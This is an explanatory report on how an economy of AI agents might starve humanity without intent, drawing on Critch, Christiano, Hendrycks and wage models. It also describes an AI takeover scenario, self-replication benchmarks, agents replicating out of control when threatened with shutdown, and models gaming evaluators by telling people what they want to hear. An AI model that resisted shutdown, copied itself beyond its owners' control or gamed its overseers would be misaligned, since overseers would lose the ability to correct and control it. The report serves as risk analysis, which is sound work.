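# Could a growing population of AI agents endanger human survival without anyone intending it?

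## The claim and what it depends on

Some researchers in AI safety argue that an economy run mostly by AI systems could kill most or all people as a by-product of its growth, without any person or AI system aiming to. They usually compare this to species that died out because people took over their habitat. The argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and with little supervision. An agent might write and test a program, or handle a firm's orders from its suppliers. In a machine economy, agents and robots do most of the production and trade, increasingly with one another.

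Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, call this outcome "unintentional omnicide" in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They use the term for the killing of all or almost all humans without any intent to kill. Their paper includes one story of how it might happen.

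### The scenario

In the story, by 2026 companies in many sectors have handed their correspondence to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because the models are cleverer and more patient than staff. Humanoid robots become common as general assistants from 2027 and soon make up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. Middle-class professionals increasingly need to own one to do their jobs.

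Around 2028 or 2029, people begin to argue publicly about whether robots are sentient. Many people consider their robots friends, and many robots argue for their own moral standing because people trained or asked them to. A growing number of jurisdictions give certain robots rights equivalent to human rights. Human politicians all but promise to follow the advice of AI systems without question, and in some countries AI systems later hold office.

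In one scenario, fleets of robots enter the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They quickly outperform people at almost every valuable task that software had not already taken over, and so become the world's main producers and consumers. Only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots in places that allow it. Stock indices come to reflect industries in which robots serve robots. Humans also become a minority of voters.

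Then solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace crops in one region after another, because they are a more profitable use of the land. Food runs short, and fewer and fewer people can compete for it. In some regions, pollution that poisons people but doesn't affect machines gets worse. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world abandoning farming, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other side effects.

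Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avert, not a forecast, and they put no numbers on land, food or prices. Their story shows that the steps could follow one another, but it isn't evidence that they would. It is odd that no charity feeds the hungry, since the robots pledge their earnings to charity. The story also stops short of human extinction. "Most remaining humans" die, but the few who own robots could presumably still buy food. An argument for extinction would have to explain what happens to those owners.

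"Unintentional" here means that nobody aims to cause the deaths, even if some people foresee them. In the scenario, many people accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. A milder, everyday version of this is what economists call an external cost, a harm that a producer causes to others and does not pay for. For example, a factory owner may know that the factory's smoke shortens lives without wanting it to.

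The killing of the violent protesters makes the scenario even harder to call unintentional. By analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, Critch and Tsimerman class an omnicide as intentional if someone sets out to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result. Their scenario therefore counts as unintentional only if the famine would have happened anyway. If the protesters might have saved the farms, the deliberate killings helped cause the deaths that followed.

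### Neighbouring dangers

The rest of the taxonomy sorts omnicides by who intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. The examples include automated drone fleets that escalate a border clash into global war, and a robotics company that releases a pathogen during a conflict with governments. These are cases of people using AI against other people. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026, misuse was also prominent among its warnings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing describes existential risks if people misuse or weaponise AI systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. Safeguards that stop a model from helping to design a bioweapon address part of that danger, but they don't affect the price of farmland.

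Deliberate killing by AI is harder to separate from the unintentional, economic story. In the paper's version, two AI systems seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots, and their human followers win a war for them. This is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. The systems keep the survivors content for a while, build an economy that doesn't need humans, and then harvest living things, including people, as material and fuel for new machines. The motive here is also economic, but the machines use up people directly, whereas in the unintentional story they use up the land that feeds people. A reader could fairly doubt whether intent marks a deep difference between the two.

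The unintentional scenario does not require any single system to go wrong. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend, and an agent that buys a field for its owner at a good price may be perfectly aligned in that sense. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), an earlier classification of large-scale harms, includes harm from AI built by a diffuse collection of creators, with no one uniquely accountable. It criticRoman Yampolskiy's previous scheme for presuming that a system's creators share a single intention. When many systems with different objectives interact, their creators may have had no intention about the combined result. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a broader catalogue, also classifies risks by intent, separately from which entity causes the harm and when. It codes 1,480 of the 1,725 potential risks extracted from other documents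 in this way.

Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of influence over the economy, the state and their own future, whether or not they die. The literature on gradual disempowerment describes how this might happen through many small handovers of work and decisions. Disempowered people could still have plenty to eat. In the omnicide scenario they lose their influence first and their food afterwards, and the loss of food needs a separate argument. Critch and Tsimerman also set aside extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, since their subject is killing.

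The general press now covers the idea too, but tends to blur these distinctions. Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (*New York Times*, September 2026) lists among the fears a slow ruin of society, in which AI ends up "hoarding all the world's economic resources" and people go without food, homes or medical care. The phrasing suggests that the AI intends this outcome, which is closer to a takeover than to a market in which people cannot afford what they need. The sceptics in the article mostly answer other fears. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says that "we are very far away" and that an escaped virus worries him far more than an escaped AI. He may well be right about escapes, but an economy could slowly price people out of food without any AI escaping. Two other critics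 quoted in the article object more generally that the belief in extinction from AI formed before the present technology existed and that people who hold it interpret every event in terms of it.

### Three conditions

Any account of this kind has to make three things plausible. The three-part division is this report's own, not Critch and Tsimerman's.

1. The machine economy can grow without people. It has to manage without them as workers, as customers and as the ones who repair the power lines. If it still needs them, famine shrinks it, and the process slows before it has killed everyone.
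2. Its growth removes or ruins something people need to live, such as food, farmland, clean water or a tolerable climate. An economy might grow enormously in deserts or in orbit and leave the farms alone.
3. Nobody stops the damage or makes up for it. Governments could forbid the conversion of farmland, owners could share their income, and the AI systems themselves might refuse to take part or might feed people.

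In the scenario, the economy grows without people because robots produce for other robots, solar panels and pollution cause the damage, and people lose the votes and purchasing power they could have used to stop it. Other scenarios have the same three parts but differ in the details. One proposal is that growth without people could begin with a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mainly with each other.

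Because all the conditions must hold together, the chance of the outcome is a product:

P(outcome) = P(growth without people) × P(damage, given such growth) × P(no remedy, given both)

If each of the three probabilities were one half, a figure with no evidence behind it, their product would be one in eight. It matters more that each probability is estimated given the conditions before it. In an economy with no use for human labour, people could not strike and governments could not collect income tax, and both are ways of forcing a remedy. So if growth without people comes true, the absence of a remedy also becomes more likely, and multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent would give too low an answer. But that growth could also make a remedy easier to provide, because an economy big enough to threaten the world's farmland could probably feed everybody with a small part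 of its output. Much of the disagreement about the claim is over whether anyone who controlled that output would choose to do this, or would have to.

### The agent economy in 2026

Agents already work in large numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a rare count from inside a laboratory. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor screens each action before the agent takes it. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000.

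These agents do not run the laboratory. Anthropic graded its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the grades. At the second-highest level, "leads", an AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level in 26 per cent of the research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At the highest level, a system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involved. Claude did this in none of the work Anthropic measured.

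A separate Anthropic study of its own workforce, from October 2026, compares the hours worked by its agents and its human staff. The agents' hours overtook the staff's in March, as Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* recounts, and by August the agents that employees direct worked about six hours for each hour of the people directing them. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) cautions that these hours count computation and tool use, and that nobody has shown how much useful work they contain. Human attention is in short supply at Anthropic, one of the companies furthest along in using agents. The company estimates that in some teams, reading everything the agents' sessions produce could take more than half the working week. Agents also spend around 80 per cent of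 their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*.

A newer outside assessment, from November 2026, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to one of Anthropic's founders, METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

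Measures from outside the laboratories are rougher. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up their use of agents, 13 percentage points more than the year before. Inc. Russia reports that result alongside data from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models. Agents on OpenRouter process about five times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as people do, 7.3 trillion against 1.4 trillion on a seven-day average. But more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens are context that the model rereads at each step. Without those tokens, the agents' total falls below 1.1 trillion. OpenAI's two agent tools had about 10 million users in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance*.

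The AI sector's revenue is still small compared with the world economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 at $105 billion a year, annualized from recent months. That is about a thousandth of world output, which is well over $100 trillion a year. But the two companies' revenue was only $30 billion a year at the start of 2026. Ten more doublings would bring it to roughly the size of today's world economy, and at this year's pace that would take under four years. Almost nobody expects that pace to last, and Anthropic told investors that it does not expect comparable growth to continue. Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's independence from humans, because human customers and the firms they own pay it.

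Electricity use is a more physical measure. The world's data centres, which run websites, storage and ordinary business software as well as AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, and between 1 and 2 per cent of the world's electricity. 8.2 billion people eating 2,300 kilocalories a day take in about 8,000 terawatt-hours of food energy a year, about sixteen times as much as the data centres use.

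An economy that could do without people would have to mine its own copper, make its own chips and keep its own power stations running. Present agents are software and depend on people for all of this. Even in computing and office jobs, AI is used much less than it could be. A labour-market study by Anthropic reports an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 per cent in office and administrative ones. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers, show no AI use in the study's data, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Anthropic Says AI is Not "Killing Jobs"*. The measure draws on how people use Claude, so a breakthrough in robotics could extend AI to more physical work before these figures showed any change. Anthropic writes in a policy paper that AI "may become a general substitute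 for human labor" if capabilities keep advancing.

For now, people can also still obstruct companies that want to build data centres near them. Anthropic's share prospectus lists political opposition to new data centres among the risks to its business and describes that opposition as "more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

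## Competition between automated firms and selection among agents

When residents keep a data centre out of one county, the company can look for land in the next one, and if it gives up, a competitor may build there instead. Growth can continue even if most people involved would prefer it to slow down, because anyone who holds back loses business to someone who doesn't. In a machine economy, the same competition would push firms to automate as fast as their rivals. It might also make some kinds of agent more common than others.

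### The production web

Critch described how this could happen to firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology companies compete to sell management software that analyses a firm's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that automate less begin to fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated firms negotiate faster and more inventively, and begin to trade mostly with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Critch calls this network the production web. It can run without input from outside companies, and within a few years software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of its companies.

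People benefit from the web for a long time. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators would struggle to argue in court that the companies are harming consumers. The companies stop using human-run banks because they are too slow, and auditors lose track of what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The web then gradually uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

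Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces the engineers before it replaces the managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, each factory takes six hours to assemble and then produces five more factories a day. If each covered a hectare, the descendants of a single factory would cover all the land on Earth in about 13 days, not accounting for the time needed to mine metal and build power stations.

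All the versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to a shared "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process among many participants that tends to run its course no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person hurries to catch up. Whoever is in front leads. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

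In the production web, competition sustains the group of firms. Critch compares it to a control loop, which corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. If a firm insists on human managers, it loses orders to firms that don't, and the economy stays about as automated as before. Closing down one aggressive company only sends its customers to another. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and design ways for firms and states to cooperate, as well as work on individual AI systems. He doesn't say how much pressure would be tolerable, and he notes that some processes of this kind protect people. For example, competition has sometimes pushed safety standards up.

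### Whether aligned systems would prevent it

Critch argues that the web could ruin people even if each AI system in it did what its owners wanted. He gives the example of an automated chief executive that follows its board's wishes closely. At first, it consults the board regularly, but this slows the company down. The board tells the executive to stop, even though the executive warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards keep being consulted, but a board that insisted on this alone would put its company at a disadvantage, and the boards fail to reach an agreement.

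In sessions at Anthropic, AI agents already spend so much time waiting for people that an agent that never had to wait could finish in about a fifth of the time.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch that this chief executive is misaligned, because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. The purpose of alignment research, he argued, is to prevent this. An aligned executive might have to invest heavily to stay competitive, but it would still let the shareholders decide what to do with the proceeds, and shareholders want to survive. Others argued similarly that honest AI advisers would warn government officials that extinction was coming, and that the few states that control most of the AI industry could force a slowdown.

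Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and argues that a small shortfall could compound over many decisions. If a system kept 99.99 per cent of its owners' intentions at each decision, after a million decisions it would have kept almost none of them, since 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But this assumes that all the errors push in the same direction and that nobody corrects them along the way, which Christiano disputes.

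Some of this disagreement is about what to call "aligned". The rest depends on how much work checking takes. If a few people could review a company's overall direction in two days, no board would need to drop that review to stay in business, but the pressure to drop the checks would be much greater if people had to approve every purchase. In 2021 Critch gave a figure, which he did not derive from anything, of 10 per cent or more for the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology in this way until humanity died out this century.

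### Owners and customers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had imagined a similar economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time for good business reasons. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could build mines, railways and factories and show all the usual signs of growth without benefiting anyone.

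In the simplest case, the whole economy would need only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can keep expanding whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots.

Alexander isn't sure that any of this could happen, and his doubts also apply to the production web. He argues that the first companies have to sell to people, because there are no other customers. Later companies can sell to those companies, but every chain of production should still lead back to a human customer. Ownership also leads back to people, even if funds own funds that own companies. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop of steel and robots, so it would have to arise by accident.

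He can think of one way for that to happen. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it ultimately serves, and each layer slightly misreads what the previous one wants, the mine could end up doing something that no person wants. He also recalls two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than 20 million dollars. No one had to pay that price, though, and someone presumably noticed. An accidental loop big enough to threaten people's food would have to go uncorrected for years while its owners lost money.

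### How quickly thrifty owners win

The owners might also lose out without any accident. Critch expects that entities that use their resources only to acquire more will tend to outcompete those that also want other things. Christiano agrees that competition pushes in this direction but thinks the process would be extremely slow. He imagines an economy in which the average saving rate is 99 per cent and one actor saves only 95 per cent, spending the rest on something it cares about. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he says, this actor's share will have fallen by about half.

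The exact answer depends on how saving leads to growth. Suppose first that an actor's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income that it saves. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the actor's wealth then grows by

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so it keeps about 69 per cent of its original share.

Now suppose instead that everyone's wealth doubles in each round, and that each actor then spends part of the whole stock and reinvests the rest. The others multiply their wealth by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per round, and this actor by 2 × 0.95 = 1.90. The economy needs about 13.5 rounds to grow 10,000-fold, which leaves the actor with

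(0.95/0.99)^13.5 ≈ 0.57

or 57 per cent of its original share. Christiano's "half" was therefore a little too pessimistic in both cases, and the actor becomes thousands of times richer in absolute terms.

A larger gap in saving changes the result a lot. The table shows the case where everyone else saves 99 per cent and the economy grows 10,000-fold.

| Actor's saving rate | Share kept, if growth is proportional to saving | Actor's wealth | Share kept, if the whole stock is reinvested each round | Actor's wealth |
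|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | × 6,900 | 57% | × 5,700 |
| 75% | 11% | × 1,070 | 2.4% | × 240 |
| 50% | 1% | × 105 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| 25% | 0.1% | × 10 | almost nothing | shrinks to about 1/11,000 |

The world now saves roughly a quarter of its income. If people kept saving at that rate while machine-run firms saved nearly everything, people's share of total wealth would fall to about a thousandth of its original size, but they would still be ten times as wealthy as they are now. They could starve only if the price of food rose faster than their wealth, which depends on land and wages. The second calculation gives a worse result because the actor spends part of its capital as well as its income, and anyone who spends more than half of the stock in each round becomes poorer in absolute terms.

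Longer growth matters less than a wider gap. If production grew in proportion to energy use until the economy used the Sun's entire output, about 20 trillion times the energy people use today, the actor saving 95 per cent would still have 29 per cent of its original share by the first calculation and 16 per cent by the second.

However, thrift is only one possible reason for growing faster. The same arithmetic applies to a firm that grows slowly because people have to approve its decisions. If it grows at half the rate of its competitors, its share falls to 1 per cent over the same 10,000-fold growth. Christiano's example leaves out this kind of disadvantage, which Critch considers the main one.

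People who care about more than growth could avoid the loss by investing in the fastest-growing firms and earning the same return as everyone else. Critch worries that they would then be financing the firms that disregard people, until those firms no longer answered to them. Christiano asked him for a concrete example of how such firms would gain the upper hand over their investors, and their exchange did not settle the question. Taxes also usually transfer much more from high savers to low savers than a gap of four percentage points would take away, so high savers would pull ahead only where governments had stopped collecting taxes.

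### Selection among agents

Agents could also face a form of selection, since the ones that people keep using get copied and the others disappear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored a version of this in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which imagines minds running on computers, some copied from human brains, that could reproduce easily. Humour, play and art take up time that such a mind could spend working. If they no longer brought any advantage, minds without them would multiply faster, and the population might end up highly productive but unable to enjoy anything. Bostrom thought that preventing this could require a single world authority strong enough to control the competition.

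*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the AI systems that companies are building now. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it usually produces selfish behaviour, so the most influential agents will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own design at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. This definition is very broad. It often covers AI systems that take over people's jobs, and it would also cover a washing machine that put a laundry out of business. The conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds, because agents can be "selfish" in this sense without being hostile to anyone.

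Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: the members of a population vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some varieties spread more than others. The Price equation shows how these combine to change a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each member leaves, Δz is the change in the trait between a member and its copies, and a bar means an average. The covariance in the first term is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of a population of agents ask their owners before doing anything legally doubtful and the other half don't. Each time firms renew their agents, they make 10 per cent more copies of each agent that doesn't ask than of each agent that does. The share that don't ask then rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent after one round, to 92 per cent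 after 25 rounds and to 99 per cent after 50.

The second term covers how the trait changes during copying. Animals have little control over this, but developers have a great deal. If they retrain every new version to ask its owner more often, they can cancel out the effect of selection.

AI agents vary, as natural selection requires, though perhaps less than Hendrycks suggests. He expects companies, armies and private users to adapt agents to their own purposes and set looser or stricter limits on what they may do. For example, one company might forbid its agents to break the law, while another might just tell them not to get caught. But most agents in use today are copies of a small number of models, so they share most of their tendencies, and much of the difference between them comes from their instructions.

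Each generation of AI agents resembles the last because people can copy software exactly, and developers reuse earlier designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. Hendrycks points out that the condition requires only similarity between generations, not biological reproduction. Features carried over from one web browser to another in this way, and Microsoft eventually rebuilt its own browser on the technology behind Google's.

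Some agents also spread more widely than others because buyers prefer them. How much this matters depends on the strength of the preference and the number of generations. Hendrycks writes that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. That might happen if agents designed and released their own successors. At present, a new generation arrives when a developer releases a model or a firm changes its set-up, which takes weeks or months and gives people time to examine it.

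### Tests of self-replication

At present, people also do the copying. An agent that could copy itself onto computers it had obtained on its own would spread whether or not anyone wanted more of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of tests for this ability, which it divides into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting a copy running on new computers, and keeping it there for a long time.

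The original version of *RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out model weights protected only by simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that cloud and financial companies require and setting up copies that would last. The study concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute reported that five top models from the third quarter of 2025 were still best at getting money and computing power and weakest at the later stages. The institute adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told to.

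*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers more models, 30 from eight families. The researchers connected each model to software that let it type commands into a computer. The model then planned a step, carried it out and looked at the result, repeating this until it had finished. Because the researchers included several sizes and versions from the same family, they could also see how the ability changed as models grew. AI systems did manage to copy themselves, which is an important step, but *RepliBench* shows how much else a copy would need to survive in the outside world, including a way to pay for its computers.

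*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. It put 21 models into work situations that set an agent's goals against its user's, for example by threatening to shut the agent down, and measured how often the agents replicated out of control and how far they went. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency toward uncontrolled replication under pressure. The researchers designed the situations to bring out this behaviour, so the result shows that ordinary pressures can trigger it, but not how often they would in normal use.

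These results are from 2025, and the models have probably improved since. Live in the Future, a blog, cites the research group Palisade for a success rate of 81 per cent in May 2026, up from 6 per cent, and extrapolates to 95 per cent around the end of the year. The figure is second-hand, and the extrapolation rests on three data points. The blog leaves open whether success on weakly protected targets will level off at 85 per cent, 95 per cent or close to 100. If the reported rise is even roughly right, the models' weakness at the later stages in 2025 no longer offers much reassurance.

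### Buyers as breeders

As long as people decide which agents get copied, the process looks more like breeding than natural selection. Farmers bred docile cattle from the aurochs, a large and dangerous wild ox, by keeping the animals they could handle. Companies that buy agents want them to be useful and follow instructions, and developers want to avoid lawsuits. An agent that cheated its owner would not stay in use for long. On this view, selection should make agents tamer with each generation, and developers can speed this up by retraining them, which breeders cannot do with cattle.

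Hendrycks's argument contains a partial answer. Buyers can only select for what they notice, so an agent that merely seems useful may spread as readily as one that is. When people try to reward a model for true answers, they reward the answers they believe are true, so a model can do well by giving answers they want to hear. He recounts the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. The dog then began pushing children in and rescuing them, and people kept giving it steaks until they realised what it was doing.

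He also expects agents to spread if they are hard to remove. A firm can easily switch off an agent that does one isolated job, but may keep a worse one that runs its accounts, orders and payroll. People already keep bad software because it is hard to remove. It is less clear how this would make agents dangerous to the firm, which still has a strong reason to replace an agent that costs it money.

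Breeding also serves the breeder and may not benefit anyone else. People have bred fighting dogs, and chickens that grow so fast their legs fail. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Hendrycks gives the example of the algorithms that choose social media content. Platforms kept the algorithms that held users' attention longest and dropped the others, which served the companies at their users' expense. Platforms that refused to use addictive methods lost out to platforms that used them.

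The comparison with breeding is therefore a better answer to Hendrycks than to Critch. Careful buyers and developers could probably keep deceitful or disobedient agents rare, at least while people still direct the development of new models. But in the production web, an agent can do harm by being good at its job. If it buys farmland cheaply and puts solar panels on it, its owner will want more agents like it, and the people who ate the food grown there have no say in the choice.

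## Wages, land and food when machines can outbid people

If someone offers a landowner more for a field than people can pay for the food grown on it, those people may lose that food. People in a rich machine economy could therefore go hungry even while output kept growing and no one took their food by force.

Famines have happened in a similar way before. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, was caused more by prices than by a failed harvest. War spending in Calcutta pushed up the price of rice, and the earnings of farm labourers and fishermen didn't keep up. Historians still disagree about how bad the harvest was. But people can starve when there is food for sale if they can't afford it, and an economy that no longer needed human labour could leave a great many people in that position.

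### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell because of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as each specializes in the goods it gives up the least to make.

Suppose a person needs 0.7 kilograms of wheat a day, which contains about 2,300 kilocalories. In a day, the person can only either grow 0.2 kilograms on the small plot of poor land available or weave one basket. A machine can produce far more of either.

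| | Wheat per day | Or baskets per day | Wheat given up for each basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 kg | 1 | 0.2 kg |
| Machine | 100 kg | 200 | 0.5 kg |

The person gives up less wheat for each basket than the machine does, so the person should weave and buy wheat. Any price between 0.2 and 0.5 kilograms of wheat a basket leaves both sides better off. Above 0.5, the machine's owner is better off having the machine weave. The person can therefore earn at most 0.5 kilograms a day, which is two and a half times what they could grow alone but still too little to live on. If the machine becomes twice as fast at weaving but no better at growing wheat, the most the person can get for a basket falls to 0.25 kilograms.

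Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says much the same in *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute. The theory shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that people will earn enough from it to live on.

Comparative advantage does guarantee that people do no worse by trading than they would alone with the same land and tools. With enough good land, the person in the example could grow 0.7 kilograms a day and refuse any worse offer. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that everyone needs a fixed amount of food and space. If new uses for land and energy push up their prices faster than people become more productive, the gains from trade may not cover those needs.

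### Why wages might fall

So far, machines have mostly raised wages by making the work people still do more valuable. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), showed how this could reverse. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and wages rise along with output per person. Once a machine can fill any job, nobody needs to pay a person more than the machine costs, and wages fall as fast as the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, as Hanson assumed, wages would fall to a thousandth of their starting level in 20 years, while the economy doubled every 18 months instead of every 16 years. He concluded that wages might fall below what a human needs to live if machines cost less than that to keep running.

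Hanson's result changes if customers want some services only from people, perhaps because a human waiter carries more status than a robot. Human wages could then rise with the economy again. In his example, a small remaining role for human labour lengthens the economy's doubling time only from 18 months to 27.

How far wages fall also depends on what else becomes plentiful. Korinek describes the history in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and population growth kept pushing the returns to labour down to subsistence level. Afterwards, labour was scarce instead, and its average returns grew to about 20 times subsistence level. Machines that can replace any worker would end that scarcity.

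In Korinek's model, machines add to the number of workers. If the stock of factories and tools stays the same, each extra machine worker lowers the pay of everyone already working, and the owners of the factories and tools gain exactly what those workers lose. The economy also gains whatever the new machine worker produces, so the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. If factories and tools increase as fast as machine workers do, wages need not fall.

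Until machines can do everything, automation has two opposing effects, which *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models separately. The range of tasks that only people can do shrinks, but better tools make people more productive at the tasks that remain. Labour income could hold up for a long time if the tools improved quickly enough.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages, even after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers. In his model, a worker earns at most the cost of the computing needed to replace them. As computing grows, wages shrink towards zero as a share of all income, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. If wages outside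 fell below what the zone could pay, moving people into it would raise total output, so a competitive economy would already have moved them.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that computing is still far too scarce to replace everyone. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and a 2023 estimate of about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, which is enough to match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing has grown rapidly since then, but replacing eight billion people would still take an enormous expansion, unless much more efficient programs could do the same work.

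The zone without AI also needs land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete for them with the rest of the economy. He thinks the loss would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of both and because wages and land rents combined would still rise. But wages could fall even if that total rises, leaving people who own no land worse off.

### What happens when land runs short

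Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land to the calculation:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is yearly output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, whether human or machine, K is equipment and buildings, and W is land or anything else in fixed supply. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. In a competitive market, it is also the share of total income that goes to the input's owners, so the wage is a × Y/L.

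This example uses exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for equipment and 0.1 for land, round numbers chosen for illustration. If labour and equipment both grow 1,000-fold and land stays fixed, output grows about 500-fold. There are 1,000 times as many workers to pay, so the wage falls by half, while the rent of a hectare rises 500-fold. If technology also improves tenfold, wages end up five times as high as before and rents 5,000 times as high. A worker could then afford many more manufactured goods, but only a thousandth as much land.

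Barnett thinks technology could keep wages rising for many years after AGI, but not for ever. Even 1 per cent annual productivity growth would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress must eventually slow. Adding more machines to the same land would then keep lowering wages. In an economy of humans alone, wages eventually stop falling because starvation reduces the number of workers, which raises pay. With machines in the economy, wages can keep falling until they barely cover the cost of running a machine.

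He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses that don't come from the equation. In the equation, wages fall slowly when land earns a small share of income, as it does today. They fall fast only if equipment lags far behind the number of machine workers or land becomes much harder to do without.

Ordinary shoppers could also push up rents. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the rent of scarce things if and only if it reduces people's total spending on automated goods. Suppose a household spends $600 a month on goods and their prices halve. If it then buys 50% more, it spends $450 and has $150 more to bid for housing. If it buys three times as much, it spends $900 and has $300 less for housing.

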